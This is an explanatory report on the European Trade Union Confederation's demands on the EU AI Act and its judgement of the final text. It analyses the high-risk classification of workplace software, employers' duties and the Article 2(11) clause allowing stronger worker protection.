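# Isabelle Schömann and the European Trade Union Confederation on the final EU AI Act, 2023–2024

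## What the ETUC asked for before the AI Act was agreed

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents national union confederations and European sector federations to the European Union (EU). In 2024 the EU adopted a general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. The ETUC judged that the Act does not adequately protect workers, but welcomed one clause that lets member states and collective agreements (contracts on pay or working conditions between a union and an employer or employers' association) give workers stronger protection. Isabelle Schömann, a labour lawyer by training and one of the ETUC's elected leaders, has been its main voice on the subject.

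Seventeen union organisations from 15 countries founded the ETUC in 1973. It now has 93 national confederations and ten European federations as members, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, says the ETUC is the only union body the EU recognises as representative across all sectors at European level. The ETUC's Executive Committee, where affiliates sit in proportion to their membership, decides policy between congresses. The ETUC set up a research centre, the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), which has its own governing bodies.

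Schömann researched labour law and workers' participation at the ETUI for 14 years. She then advised the board that checks the quality of the European Commission's impact assessments (ETUC biography, 2023). The ETUC's congress elected her confederal secretary in 2019 and deputy general secretary in May 2023 (Social Europe author profile). Her portfolio included AI in both posts.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which sets goals that each state writes into its own law. Its design comes from product safety. The Act bans a few uses of AI, allows "high-risk" systems only under set requirements, and places few or no requirements on the rest. Annex III lists the sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including employment. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it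 on the market. Fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system and at work is the employer. Odile Chagny (2025), in *Règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle*, points out that the Act's main purpose is to spread the use of AI by making people trust it, and that lawmakers did not write it for the workplace. Unions had little part in the preparation. By Chagny's account, one of the 52 experts whom the Commission appointed in 2018 to advise on AI came from a union, and unions sent 20 of the more than 1,215 responses to the 2020 public consultation.

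### The resolution of December 2022

In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission wrote that AI in recruitment, and in situations affecting workers' rights, would "always" count as high-risk. The ETUC's Executive Committee quoted that passage in a resolution it adopted on 6 December 2022, and called the draft law that followed the White Paper "more than disappointing". The ETUC (2022) held that the AI Act was not suitable for regulating AI at work, and asked for a separate directive.

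The ETUC's complaint was partly practical. The Commission had classed systems for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, but a provider could assess its own product and certify that it met the law and standards that nobody had yet written. The employer, as the system's user, had a right to know how it worked, but workers' representatives had no right to be informed of a decision or consulted before the employer made it. The draft resolution, which the ETUC (2022) prepared with Schömann as the confederal secretary in charge, made these criticisms without proposing a remedy. The adopted version adds that a third party should check conformity, with unions involved.

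The ETUC's more serious objection was legal. The Commission based the Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which concerns the internal market and excludes measures on the rights and interests of workers. The ETUC could have accepted this basis for a law that dealt only with product safety. But the draft also governed the use of AI, and according to its first recital, the regulation would prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorised them to. The Act could therefore not protect workers itself and might stop member states from doing so. The ETUC thought this endangered national rules on health and safety and on workers' participation. A recital only guides the interpretation of a law, so the risk depended on how courts would read the text, but the concern was reasonable because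 an EU regulation overrides conflicting national law.

The ETUC wanted the directive to be based on Article 153 TFEU, the article on social policy, and to set minimum standards. It would cover algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to hire, schedule, direct, monitor, rate or dismiss workers, whether or not the software contains AI. The Commission had already proposed rules of this kind for platform work in 2021. The ETUC objected that those rules would not cover the warehouses of large online retailers, which also use such systems.

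Under the ETUC's plan, an employer would have to fully involve unions and workers' representatives in assessing a system's effects on working conditions, fundamental rights and equality before introducing it, and repeat the assessment regularly. The employer would tell them what data the system was trained on, what it processes and why, how long it stores the results and who can see them, which jobs it affects, and what new psychological or physical risks it might bring. Representatives could call in outside experts at the employer's expense. Individual workers would get a plain-language explanation and the right to have an algorithmic decision checked and revised.

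The ETUC wanted to ban outright the collection of data on workers' emotional state, predictions that threaten workers' fundamental rights, such as the right to join a union, and fully automated decisions about the employment relationship. A human would have to make those decisions, using criteria agreed with the workers' side, and the law would protect a manager who overruled the software. Employers could use monitoring software only under an agreement with a union or workers' representatives. A worker's individual consent would not be enough, because the employer holds more power than the worker.

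The ETUC's demands depend heavily on employers having someone to negotiate with. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collective agreements covered 32% of employees in 2019, down from 46% in 1985, according to Sandrine Cazes's *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023). In a workplace with no union or elected representatives, the ETUC's rule would amount to a ban on algorithmic monitoring. The resolution offers only "national flexibility, if needed" to address such differences between labour markets.

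### Parliament's two votes and the two objections

Five months later, in May 2023, the European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees gave the ETUC something to welcome when they backed a negotiating position by 84 votes to 7, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament followed on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The privacy association IAPP reported that the trilogue was due to begin that evening. In a trilogue, Parliament, the Council of member state governments and the Commission settle the text of an EU law in closed negotiations.

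After the committee vote in May, the ETUC's *MEPs leave workers' rights loophole in AI Act* listed two gains: a duty to consult workers and their representatives before introducing AI at work, and a duty to assess its impact on fundamental rights. The ETUC's *AI* press release of 14 June added a third, an opening clause, which is a provision that allows national rules to depart from an EU law. This one would let national legislators limit the use of AI to protect workers, which directly addressed the worry about the first recital. In May the ETUC put the loophole in the headline and did not mention a separate directive. In June it used the headline both to credit Parliament with protecting workers' rights and to demand the directive.

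The ETUC overstated the case in both releases when it claimed that the Commission's proposal contained no rules on the use of AI in the workplace. In its own resolution, it acknowledged that the Commission had classed hiring, promotion and dismissal systems as high-risk. In December, the ETUC had instead criticised the lack of any role for workers.

The loophole was Parliament's change to Article 6. The Commission's draft treated every system listed in Annex III as high-risk. Parliament added the condition that the system must also pose a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider would judge this before the product reached the market, when, the ETUC argued, it is practically impossible to establish how much harm the product will do. Providers would therefore admit that their software carries some risk to workers but call that risk insignificant. The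 ETUC read the Act as restricting AI at work only where the risk was significant, so the provider's assessment of its own product would decide whether workers got any protection.

Parliament had foreseen part of the problem and required providers to notify an authority when they claimed the exemption. The ETUC did not believe this would help, because it predicted that providers would seek out the country with the weakest supervisor. In June it added that the "significant risk" test violated the precautionary principle, which allows lawmakers to act on a plausible danger before anyone has proved the harm. Schömann wanted the words "significant risk" deleted.

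IndustriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions and an ETUC affiliate, raised the same point in milder terms. It said that the wording was vague, that the risk was "difficult to determine in advance", and that the extra condition could weaken workers' protection against harm to their health and safety. It too called for a separate legal instrument.

There is a case for some filter because Annex III describes broad areas of use, and a list without exceptions would cover trivial tools along with dangerous ones. The ETUC's prediction about providers was also untested in 2023, when no provider had yet had to classify a system. But the incentive it described is clear, since a company classifies its own system and avoids the costs of the high-risk label if it decides the label doesn't apply. The final Act kept a reworded exemption in Article 6(3).

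The ETUC's other objection concerned technical standards. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves private standardisation bodies to decide what a provider must do to meet them. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes the standard on, say, data quality or human oversight decides much of what the law requires in practice. In the resolution, the ETUC complained that companies can "buy influence" in these bodies. Schömann said in May that rules on AI should come from democratic debate, not from what she saw as a "behind-the-closed-doors" process under corporate control. Parliament's text called for a balanced representation of interests, but the ETUC replied that it contained no measures to achieve it.

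The ETUC gave no figures on who sits in the standards committees, either in the resolution or in the two releases. Unions do have some involvement in standards work, as the ETUC's staff list shows a Standardisation Committee of its own and several officers who work on the subject. The ETUC's objection does not depend on figures about committee membership. An engineering committee can settle how to measure a system's error rate, but how many wrongful rejections of job applicants are acceptable is a political question, and the ETUC argued that an elected legislature should answer it.

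### The evidence for consultation

In both releases the ETUC supported its demand for consultation by citing a recent OECD report. It wrote that workers are more likely to report positive effects of AI where they have been consulted "through their trade unions". The report is likely *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which Lane, Williams and Broecke published in March 2023. It is based on an OECD survey, run in early 2022, of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

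Cazes reports that workers who use AI were more likely to say it had improved their performance and working conditions if their company consulted workers or their representatives about new technology. The gap was 9 percentage points for health and safety. The ETUC's paraphrase is narrower than the finding, because the question also covered direct consultation with workers and did not single out unions.

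This is a correlation from an OECD survey taken at a single point in time, and Cazes states that the analysis cannot establish causality. Consultation may lead employers to introduce AI more carefully, or people may think better of a system when someone has asked for their opinion, even if little has changed. Well-run firms might also both consult more and choose better software. Cazes found a similar pattern in a much larger European survey of 45,420 establishments, where the drop in heavy lifting associated with AI was 3 percentage points larger in workplaces with a works council and 4 points larger in those with health and safety representatives. But that survey also covered a single point in time, and one of its results, on repetitive arm movements under monitoring software, went against the pattern.

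In a laboratory experiment, also for the OECD, Anna Milanez had workers in three German manufacturing firms try out a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains while improving the jobs. So consultation can work, at least in a simulation and in a country where works councils have legal standing. It is still unclear how often it works in ordinary firms. The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with over 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers, but its December brief based on them, *The employment impact of AI*, deals with jobs and hiring.

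### Before the last round of talks

Parliament and the Council went into the trilogue with different texts, and the ETUC found fault with both. Chagny notes that Parliament had added the consultation duty, the fundamental rights assessment and further banned systems. The Council had already settled its position in December 2022, so Parliament's negotiators had to persuade the governments to accept these points. Both texts exempted some listed systems from the high-risk class, in the Council's case those whose output was purely accessory to a decision. Only the Commission's original draft treated every listed system as high-risk. On this question the ETUC therefore defended the Commission's draft against Parliament, although it had found that draft very disappointing and had just praised Parliament.

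The final round ended on 8 December 2023 after more than 37 hours, by Agence Europe's count. Three days earlier, the CFDT, one of France's large union confederations, had warned that the French government was becoming an obstacle. In *N'opposons pas l'innovation et l'indispensable régulation*, its national secretary, Luc Mathieu (2023), wrote that France was increasingly setting innovation against regulation in the trilogue. He argued that Europe needs regulation to find its own path between the United States and China, and that public and private sector workers expected guarantees against the fast and opaque spread of AI systems. Although he described the law as creating no new rights, he asked the government to support an ambitious text, with social dialogue and collective bargaining as its counterpart at work.

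## The agreed text of 2023–2024 and the ETUC's judgement of it

The negotiators reached a provisional deal on the night of 8–9 December 2023, but officials still had to draft the final text. Parliament adopted it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, as AK Europa (2024), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, reported. The Act is dated 13 June, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans have applied since February 2025. The duties of employers who use high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

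### The negotiators' case

Parliament's lead negotiators, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, presented the deal as good for both rights and business. In the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release, Benifei said it would keep rights and freedoms at the centre of AI development, while Tudorache stressed protection against abuse by public authorities and support for small firms. They could point to a mandatory assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, a right to complain, a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, and fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of global turnover. The only workplace measure the release mentions is the ban on emotion recognition. Breton (2023), writing for the Commission in *The European AI Act is here!*, described the law as a "launchpad" for European startups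 that balanced user safety with innovation.

A better argument for the Act, from a worker's point of view, is that the maker of a high-risk hiring tool must manage its risks, test it and check its training data for bias before selling it anywhere in the EU. The negotiators did not make this argument. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the articles that set out these duties. The duties help applicants to firms with no union as much as anyone else, while the ETUC's plan depended on workers having representatives.

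When Parliament adopted the Act, Benifei said that more regulation of AI at work might follow, according to *European Parliament Passes EU AI Act*, a news article from SHRM, the American association of personnel managers.

### What the unions and their allies said

The ETUC also treated the Act as a beginning, though a poor one. It titled its release *AI Act sets stage for Directive on AI systems in the workplace*. It clearly welcomed only the opening clause, Article 2(11), which concerns what others may do for workers rather than what the Act itself does. In its March 2025 resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers Not Just for Profit*, the ETUC found that the Act lacks protections specific to the workplace. In a 2026 statement published by industriAll Europe, Schömann called the Act "an important first step" that "did little" to make employers respect workers' rights and safety standards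 when introducing AI.

IndustriAll Europe was more specific about the gains and losses. Before the Act was adopted, it welcomed the opening clause and the new duty to inform workers and their unions about high-risk systems, but regretted that lawmakers had moved consultation into a recital. Isabelle Barthès, then its acting joint general secretary, said "it is not enough" and called for a directive providing for proper information and consultation before employers introduce AI in the workplace.

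The Austrian Chamber of Labour, a statutory body representing employees and separate from the unions, had written to the negotiators before the last round. According to AK Europa's account after the deal, it wanted a fixed list of high-risk uses with no further criteria to interpret, and co-determination rights for employees' representatives at work. It got neither, but in May 2024 it credited the Act with the ban on emotion recognition, strict requirements for recruitment and appraisal systems, and a duty on employers to give staff enough AI training. Its main worry was AI systems outside the high-risk class, which the Act leaves largely unregulated while vendors keep bringing out new products that monitor workers or allocate their tasks.

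Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a senior researcher at the ETUI, was much harsher. In *The AI Act*, an article for Social Europe subtitled "deregulation in disguise", she argued that the Commission and the Council had always wanted a law that restricted the industry as little as possible. As evidence she quoted Breton on startups leading "the global AI race", though the wording in his written statement, "the global race for trustworthy AI", supports her argument slightly less. She also pointed to loopholes. The new filter might let dangerous systems out of the high-risk class, and lower caps on fines for small companies might tempt large ones to hand their riskiest projects to startups.

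Ponce Del Castillo wrote within days of the deal and acknowledged that a full analysis would have to wait for the text. "Deregulation" is too strong a word for the Act's effect on the workplace, because the Act put new duties on the makers and users of hiring and monitoring software, and the opening clause lets states keep stronger rules. Her suspicion of the filter deserves more attention, because it determines whether most of those duties apply.

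### Which workplace software counts as high-risk

Point 4 of Annex III covers recruitment software, including tools that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers software that decides on job terms, promotion or dismissal, assigns tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates performance. This is close to what the ETUC meant by algorithmic management, except that point 4 covers only software that contains AI.

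Yusifli (2025), in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traces the exemption from this list back to June 2022, when some governments thought the list too broad and the Czech presidency of the Council circulated a paper of options. Under one option, a system that decides without a human would always be high-risk, and a system that only advises would be high-risk if its output could cause serious harm. Parliament instead added its "significant risk" condition in June 2023. The wording that became law appeared in a compromise text of 26 January 2024. It keeps Parliament's phrase and adds the earlier criterion of how much the software influences the decision.

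In the European Commission's online text of *Article 6*, a system on the list is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is open only to a system that has one of these purposes (the examples are illustrations, not the law's):

- to perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by vacancy;
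- to improve the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished appraisal;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- to prepare for an assessment that Annex III covers, for example by translating applicants' certificates.

Even then, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their performance at work. The Act takes this definition from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

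A provider who claims the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and enter the system in a public EU database. It must give the assessment to a national authority on request. No authority has to approve the claim first.

Article 6 is not quite clear about how the conditions combine. Yusifli reads them as cumulative, so a system with one of the four purposes must also pose no significant risk, not materially affect the decision's outcome, and not profile anyone. But under the article, the exemption "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled", so a provider could argue that having one of the four purposes is enough. The two readings could differ on whether the exemption covers a tool that only prepares a decision but still materially affects its outcome.

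On either reading, the ETUC's objection of June 2023 is much weaker against the final Act. The ETUC predicted that providers would admit some risk to workers and call it insignificant. That is no longer enough to avoid high-risk classification, because the system must also have one of the four purposes, and software that scores applicants or rates workers will nearly always profile them, which rules out an exception. In Parliament's version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, while in the final Act it is high-risk unless the provider can justify an exception. IndustriAll Europe's complaint that a system counts as high-risk only if it causes "significant harm" describes something closer to the older rule.

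Part of the objection still applies, because the provider judges its own product before anyone has used it at work. The Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but does not define when a risk is significant. AlgorithmWatch's *AI & labor law* criticises Article 3's definition of "significant risk", but the final Article 3 contains no such definition. Parliament's version would have required the provider to notify an authority. Under the final text, the provider registers the system in the public database and hands over its full assessment only on request. A coalition of digital and human rights groups concluded in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) that classification had become "a self-regulatory exercise", although it noted that most providers must explain in the database why they do not consider a system high-risk.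 The coalition did not name the ETUC among its contributors.

Yusifli thinks large-scale misclassification is unlikely, but describes two ways around the rules. An employer can split recruitment among several tools, so that one drafts the ideal candidate's profile, another chooses who sees the advertisement, another matches keywords in CVs and a chatbot conducts the first interview. Each tool may seem to perform a narrow task, although together they largely determine who gets the job. Or a vendor can present profiling as simple data processing, for instance when its tool infers how well someone communicates from their writing style. This second approach looks legally weak, since the inference evaluates a personal aspect whatever the vendor calls it. Splitting the process is the more serious problem because Article 6 classifies systems one at a time.

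No one knows how often providers will try any of this, because the rules for listed systems do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments did not change the exemption itself, as Osborne Clarke's copy shows.

### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires an employer who uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Under paragraph 7, which is written for the workplace, the employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers "that they will be subject to" the system before using it.

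The 2021 draft had no such rule, so Article 26(7) is a real but small gain. It requires employers to announce that the system is coming, but not to give the details about data and affected jobs that the ETUC had asked for. An employer can comply after it has chosen the product and signed the contract, when there is little left to discuss.

The ETUC lost most on consultation. The final articles omit the duty to consult workers and their unions that Parliament had proposed. Recital 92 leaves in place the duties to inform and consult that already exist in other EU and national laws. That matters in countries where those laws are strong, but it adds nothing for workers in firms too small for the laws to apply, or in countries that enforce them badly. Chagny is more hopeful. She agrees that the Act gives workers' representatives few rights, but argues that its rules on information and training,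 together with the GDPR, give them many ways to exert influence. This seems right for representatives who have the time and expertise to use them.

The fundamental rights assessment, another gain the ETUC had welcomed in June 2023, now applies to a minority of employers. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* requires it of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Article 27 therefore requires a bank to assess its credit-scoring system but not the software it uses to hire staff.

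Where the duty applies, the employer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. Under Recital 96, the employer "could" involve representatives of the people affected, but does not have to. The AlgorithmWatch paper reports that negotiators removed a binding requirement late in the negotiations. It also objects that the employer must list the risks and plan a response, but has no explicit duty to decide whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Yusifli doubts that such a form would catch gradual harm, such as scheduling software that squeezes out breaks. She is confident that few systems will escape the high-risk class, partly because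 of this assessment, although she acknowledges that most private employers need not carry it out.

The ETUC came closest to getting what it wanted on emotion recognition. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Ponce Del Castillo asked what counts as safety and whether workers would have a say in it. Her example, a system that detects when a driver falls asleep, does not need the exception, because Recital 18 of the final text excludes fatigue from the definition of an emotion. An employer who monitors stress and calls it health care is a harder case. Yusifli fears that employers could collect a great deal of sensitive data this way and later use it for something else, and she finds no adequate safeguard in the Act.

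The ETUC had less success with two other bans on its list. It wanted to outlaw predictions that threaten rights such as joining a union. The Act bans systems that deduce union membership from biometric data, such as facial images, but that ban does not stop a company from inferring it from messages or from who talks to whom. The Act also does not forbid fully automated dismissal. It requires human oversight of the system, which is less than the ETUC's demand that a human make the decision. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, but as Yusifli points out, most systems at work assist a manager.

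### A warehouse as an example

Suppose a private warehouse company buys software that ranks job applicants, assigns shifts and rates staff by how fast and accurately they pick orders. The ranking and rating functions are on the Annex III list. Because they evaluate individuals from their personal data, the vendor cannot use the exemption, and both are high-risk.

The shift function is less clearly high-risk. If the software gives the best shifts to the fastest or most reliable workers, it profiles them and is high-risk too. If it only matches workers' available hours to the number of orders expected, it does not allocate work by behaviour or personal traits. It might still count as making decisions that affect the terms of employment. A vendor that sells scheduling as a separate product has a strong incentive to argue that it doesn't, and a court may have to decide.

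Once the duties apply, the company must tell its workers, and any representatives they have, before it starts using the high-risk functions. It must also tell applicants that such a system helps make decisions about them. Someone competent must oversee the software and have the authority to overrule it. A worker who loses a promotion because the software rated them badly can ask for an explanation and complain to the market surveillance authority. According to Ponce Del Castillo's summary of the deal, legal persons can also complain, which should include unions. The GDPR may also require the company to carry out a data protection impact assessment, for which it must use the information the vendor supplies.

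The Act does not oblige the company to consult anyone, to pay for an expert whom the workers choose, or to reach an agreement before it monitors them. A worker who gets an explanation of a rating has no right under the Act to have it changed. The company does not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, since a warehouse is not a public service, or register that it uses the software. The vendor registers the product, so a union could find it in the EU database but not see there which warehouses have bought it. The Act also does not limit the pace of work that the software sets.

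*Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems*, from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, warns that an employer who complies with the AI Act may still be using a system unlawfully. Health and safety law, the GDPR and national labour law also apply to the warehouse. If the buyer were a public hospital, it would also have to assess the software's effect on fundamental rights, though it could do so without consulting its staff.

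## Article 2(11): the clause that allows stronger protection for workers

Article 2(11) leaves the EU and its member states free to keep or adopt rules that are "more favourable to workers in terms of protecting their rights" when employers use AI systems. They may also encourage or allow collective agreements more favourable to workers. The clause has applied since February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one. A national law or collective agreement can therefore already bind employers whose duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027.

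### From Parliament's amendment to the final text

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such clause. Labour lawyers criticised the omission, as the Italian labour law scholar Chiara Cristofolini recalls in *Navigating the impact of AI systems in the workplace* (2024). The European Parliament added one on 14 June 2023 as Article 2(5c). Negotiators hardly changed it in the trilogue; they put "the Union" before "Member States" and tidied the grammar of the part on collective agreements. It is the only one of the three improvements the ETUC listed on 14 June that the final Act kept intact.

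Less of Parliament's wording survived in the accompanying recital. Parliament's version stated that the Act should not undermine the rights and interests of employed persons, and it explicitly protected national rules on "information, consultation and participation". It also said that nothing should prevent the Commission from proposing a law on workers affected by AI. The final Recital 9 still protects strikes, collective bargaining and national labour law, but omits these lines. The last omission matters little, since Article 2(11) itself lists the Union among those who may adopt better rules for workers.

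In June 2023 the ETUC referred to an "opening clause for national legislators", but Article 2(11) also covers EU laws and collective agreements. IndustriAll Europe praised the agreed text for "explicitly allowing Member States to maintain or introduce laws" that protect workers better, and it also mentioned collective agreements. Ponce Del Castillo (2024) of the ETUI called the clause "forward-looking" in *The EU's AI Act*, mainly because it leaves the Commission free to propose an instrument dedicated to AI at work.

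### Why the Act needed an opening clause

An internal market regulation replaces differing national rules with one set, so that a company that meets them can sell its product in every member state. Some governments had already considered their own AI rules, and according to Recital 3 of the adopted text, differing national rules could fragment the market. The draft therefore barred national restrictions on AI, which worried the ETUC, and the final text keeps that bar in its first recital. Because the bar covers the use of AI, it could block a national law that forbids employers to rate staff by software without a union's agreement.

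Recital 9 already protects national labour law, but it gives as its example law that is "not specific to AI systems" and pursues public interest aims other than the Act's. General rules on dismissal or working time meet both conditions. A law written for AI at work needs Article 2(11) because it fails the first condition and probably the second, since the Act's own aims include health, safety and fundamental rights.

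Article 2(11) gives a government a text to point to when it protects workers more strongly than the Act does. Without the clause, the government would have to convince a court, possibly after years of litigation, that the Act never had the power to stop it because Article 114 TFEU does not extend to workers' rights. That argument may be right, in which case Article 2(11) only confirms a power that member states already had.

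### The precedent in data protection law

The GDPR also has an opening clause for employment, which the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has read strictly. The legal news site JD Supra explains that Article 88 lets member states provide "more specific rules", by law or collective agreement, to protect employees when employers process their data. The CJEU's judgment in *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023) concerned lessons that schools in the German state of Hesse streamed by video during the pandemic. The state asked pupils or their parents for consent, but not the teachers. The education minister argued that Hesse's data protection law made the teachers' consent unnecessary.

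The Court ruled that a national rule counts as "more specific" only if its content is particular to the field and distinct from the GDPR's general rules, Agence Europe reported. The rule must also contain the safeguards for employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights that Article 88(2) requires. If the rule does not meet these conditions, the national court must check whether it can still serve as a legal basis under another article of the GDPR, according to the law firm Wiggin.

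In December 2024 the Court applied similar reasoning to agreements. In *K GmbH* (Case C-65/23), a German employer had sent staff data to its parent company's servers in the United States to test a cloud-based personnel system. The employer relied on a works agreement, a contract between an employer and a works council. The Court held that such an agreement must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including that the processing be necessary, and that national courts may fully review whether it does.

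Article 2(11) requires a rule to be more favourable to workers, rather than more specific, and the Act doesn't list what the rule must contain. This gives lawmakers and negotiators more freedom but less guidance. A law that only restates the AI Act would not qualify, because it would be no more favourable. Software that rates or schedules people usually runs on personal data, so an agreement about it must also comply with the GDPR, and a union cannot give up its members' data protection rights in exchange for a bonus.

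### Limits in the wording

The clause covers "the use of AI systems by employers". A member state may forbid employers to use a certain kind of software, but Article 2(11) does not let it ban the sale of that software or require vendors to build a different version for its market. Even a ban on use has to respect the rest of EU law, and a company could challenge a sweeping ban as a disproportionate barrier to trade. Cristofolini calls the Act a "minimum shared framework" that leaves room for better rules. This is right for the use of AI at work, but the Act largely sets the maximum as well as the minimum for how AI products are designed and sold.

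The digital rights group CDT (2025) points out that an employer that writes its own software can be both provider and deployer. A national law could then regulate how the company uses the system on its staff, but could do little to regulate how the company builds and tests it.

It is also unclear whether the clause covers job applicants. It protects "workers", which is not one of the 68 terms defined in Article 3, and applicants do not work for the employer yet. Cristofolini discusses a similar gap in the ban on emotion recognition in the "workplace", which on a narrow reading might not apply to recruitment. She favours the wider reading because EU discrimination law protects people looking for work as well as those who have it. The same argument should help applicants under Article 2(11), though a court might not accept it.

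The clause does not require member states to act, and it sets no deadline or minimum content. It only lets governments encourage or allow agreements, so it does not give unions a right to bargain over AI.

The Act does not define "more favourable" either. A union might accept closer monitoring in return for higher pay, or a law might ban wearable sensors that also warn workers of heat stress. Whether these are more favourable depends on whether one compares single rules or the whole package, and on whether every worker has to be better off or only most. The Act allows "more restrictive laws" on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in public places, which is a much easier test. Most of the ETUC's demands avoid the difficulty, because a right to consultation takes nothing away from workers.

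### What the warehouse workers could gain

The warehouse company will have to announce the high-risk functions of its software, but it will not have to negotiate about them. A national law could require the company to consult workers before buying the software, pay for an expert of their choice and correct wrong ratings. The law could also forbid dismissal by software alone. A collective agreement could do the same for this one company and add details too specific for a general law, such as the maximum number of items per hour or which ratings count towards promotion.

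Workers might want to negotiate the pace of work, for example. In Social Europe's *Algorithmic management* (2024), Gerard Rinse Oosterwijk of the Foundation for European Progressive Studies describes research by the Swedish union Handels on warehouses where staff follow automated instructions through headsets. They had no time to rest or talk to colleagues, and they could not overrule an instruction even when a package was too heavy. An agreement could give them the right to do so. Oosterwijk also mentions the "data shop steward", a union representative for data questions whom Norway's main union and employer confederations recognise in their 2022–2025 agreement. Norway is outside the EU, but the AI Act would not stop a union and an employer in a member state from copying the idea.

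Article 2(11) is also useful for the shift function, which may or may not be high-risk. The clause applies to all AI systems, so a law or an agreement can regulate automated scheduling before a court decides whether it is high-risk. If the scheduler only follows rules that people wrote, it is not an AI system under the Act, and the Act does not prevent national rules on it.

An agreement could also build on the parts of the Act where workers' representatives could get involved, which Ponce Del Castillo listed in her June 2024 article. They could take part in risk assessments and in human oversight, since trained employees may notice when a system behaves oddly or serves a purpose it was not meant for. They could ask for the instructions for use, training and a voluntary code of conduct, or press the employer to comply before the deadline. National unions can take part in European standard-setting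 through the ETUC, though without a vote.

Representatives may request most of these, but an employer may refuse; an agreement would turn them into rights. The Act's training requirement has become weaker since she wrote. It originally required employers to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who deal with AI. Since July 2026 they only have to support its development, and the Future of Life Institute's text adds that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. A union that wants a fixed number of training hours now has more reason to negotiate for it.

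The workers cannot use Article 2(11) to make the vendor remove the speed rating from its product, reclassify the shift function or change how it tested the ranking for bias. Their employer can promise to switch the rating off or buy a different product. If many customers did so, vendors might adapt, but a single warehouse has little influence.

### Two laws and two agreements

In May 2021, three years before the AI Act existed, Spain gave works councils in all sectors a right to information about algorithms. Royal Decree-Law 9/2021, best known for treating delivery riders as employees, requires companies to tell the councils the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. This goes further than the announcement under Article 26(7), because it covers how the system works and is not limited to high-risk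 AI, but it does not give the works council a say in the decision.

Spain did not need Article 2(11) to adopt its rule in 2021, but the word "maintaining" in the clause now protects that rule. The rule would probably have survived without the clause because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 92*, the Act leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers untouched. Article 2(11) still protects the rule more firmly than a recital does.

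Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 came after Article 2(11) took effect but makes little use of it, although the clause allows much stronger protection for workers. Article 11 of the law requires AI at work to be safe, reliable, transparent and non-discriminatory, and to respect human dignity. Employers must tell workers that they use AI, but only in the cases already covered by an older decree, which since 2023 has applied only to fully automated systems. They may therefore not have to disclose a tool that assists a manager. The law also states that it creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act.

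Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) describes an Italian cross-industry agreement of 15 April 2024 that amended a national collective agreement and extended it to AI companies, among others. It provides for new positions, such as AI ethics experts, who are to assess the effects of AI in a company and minimise the replacement of workers. It also emphasises retraining. Eurofound mentions no right for workers to block or change an AI system.

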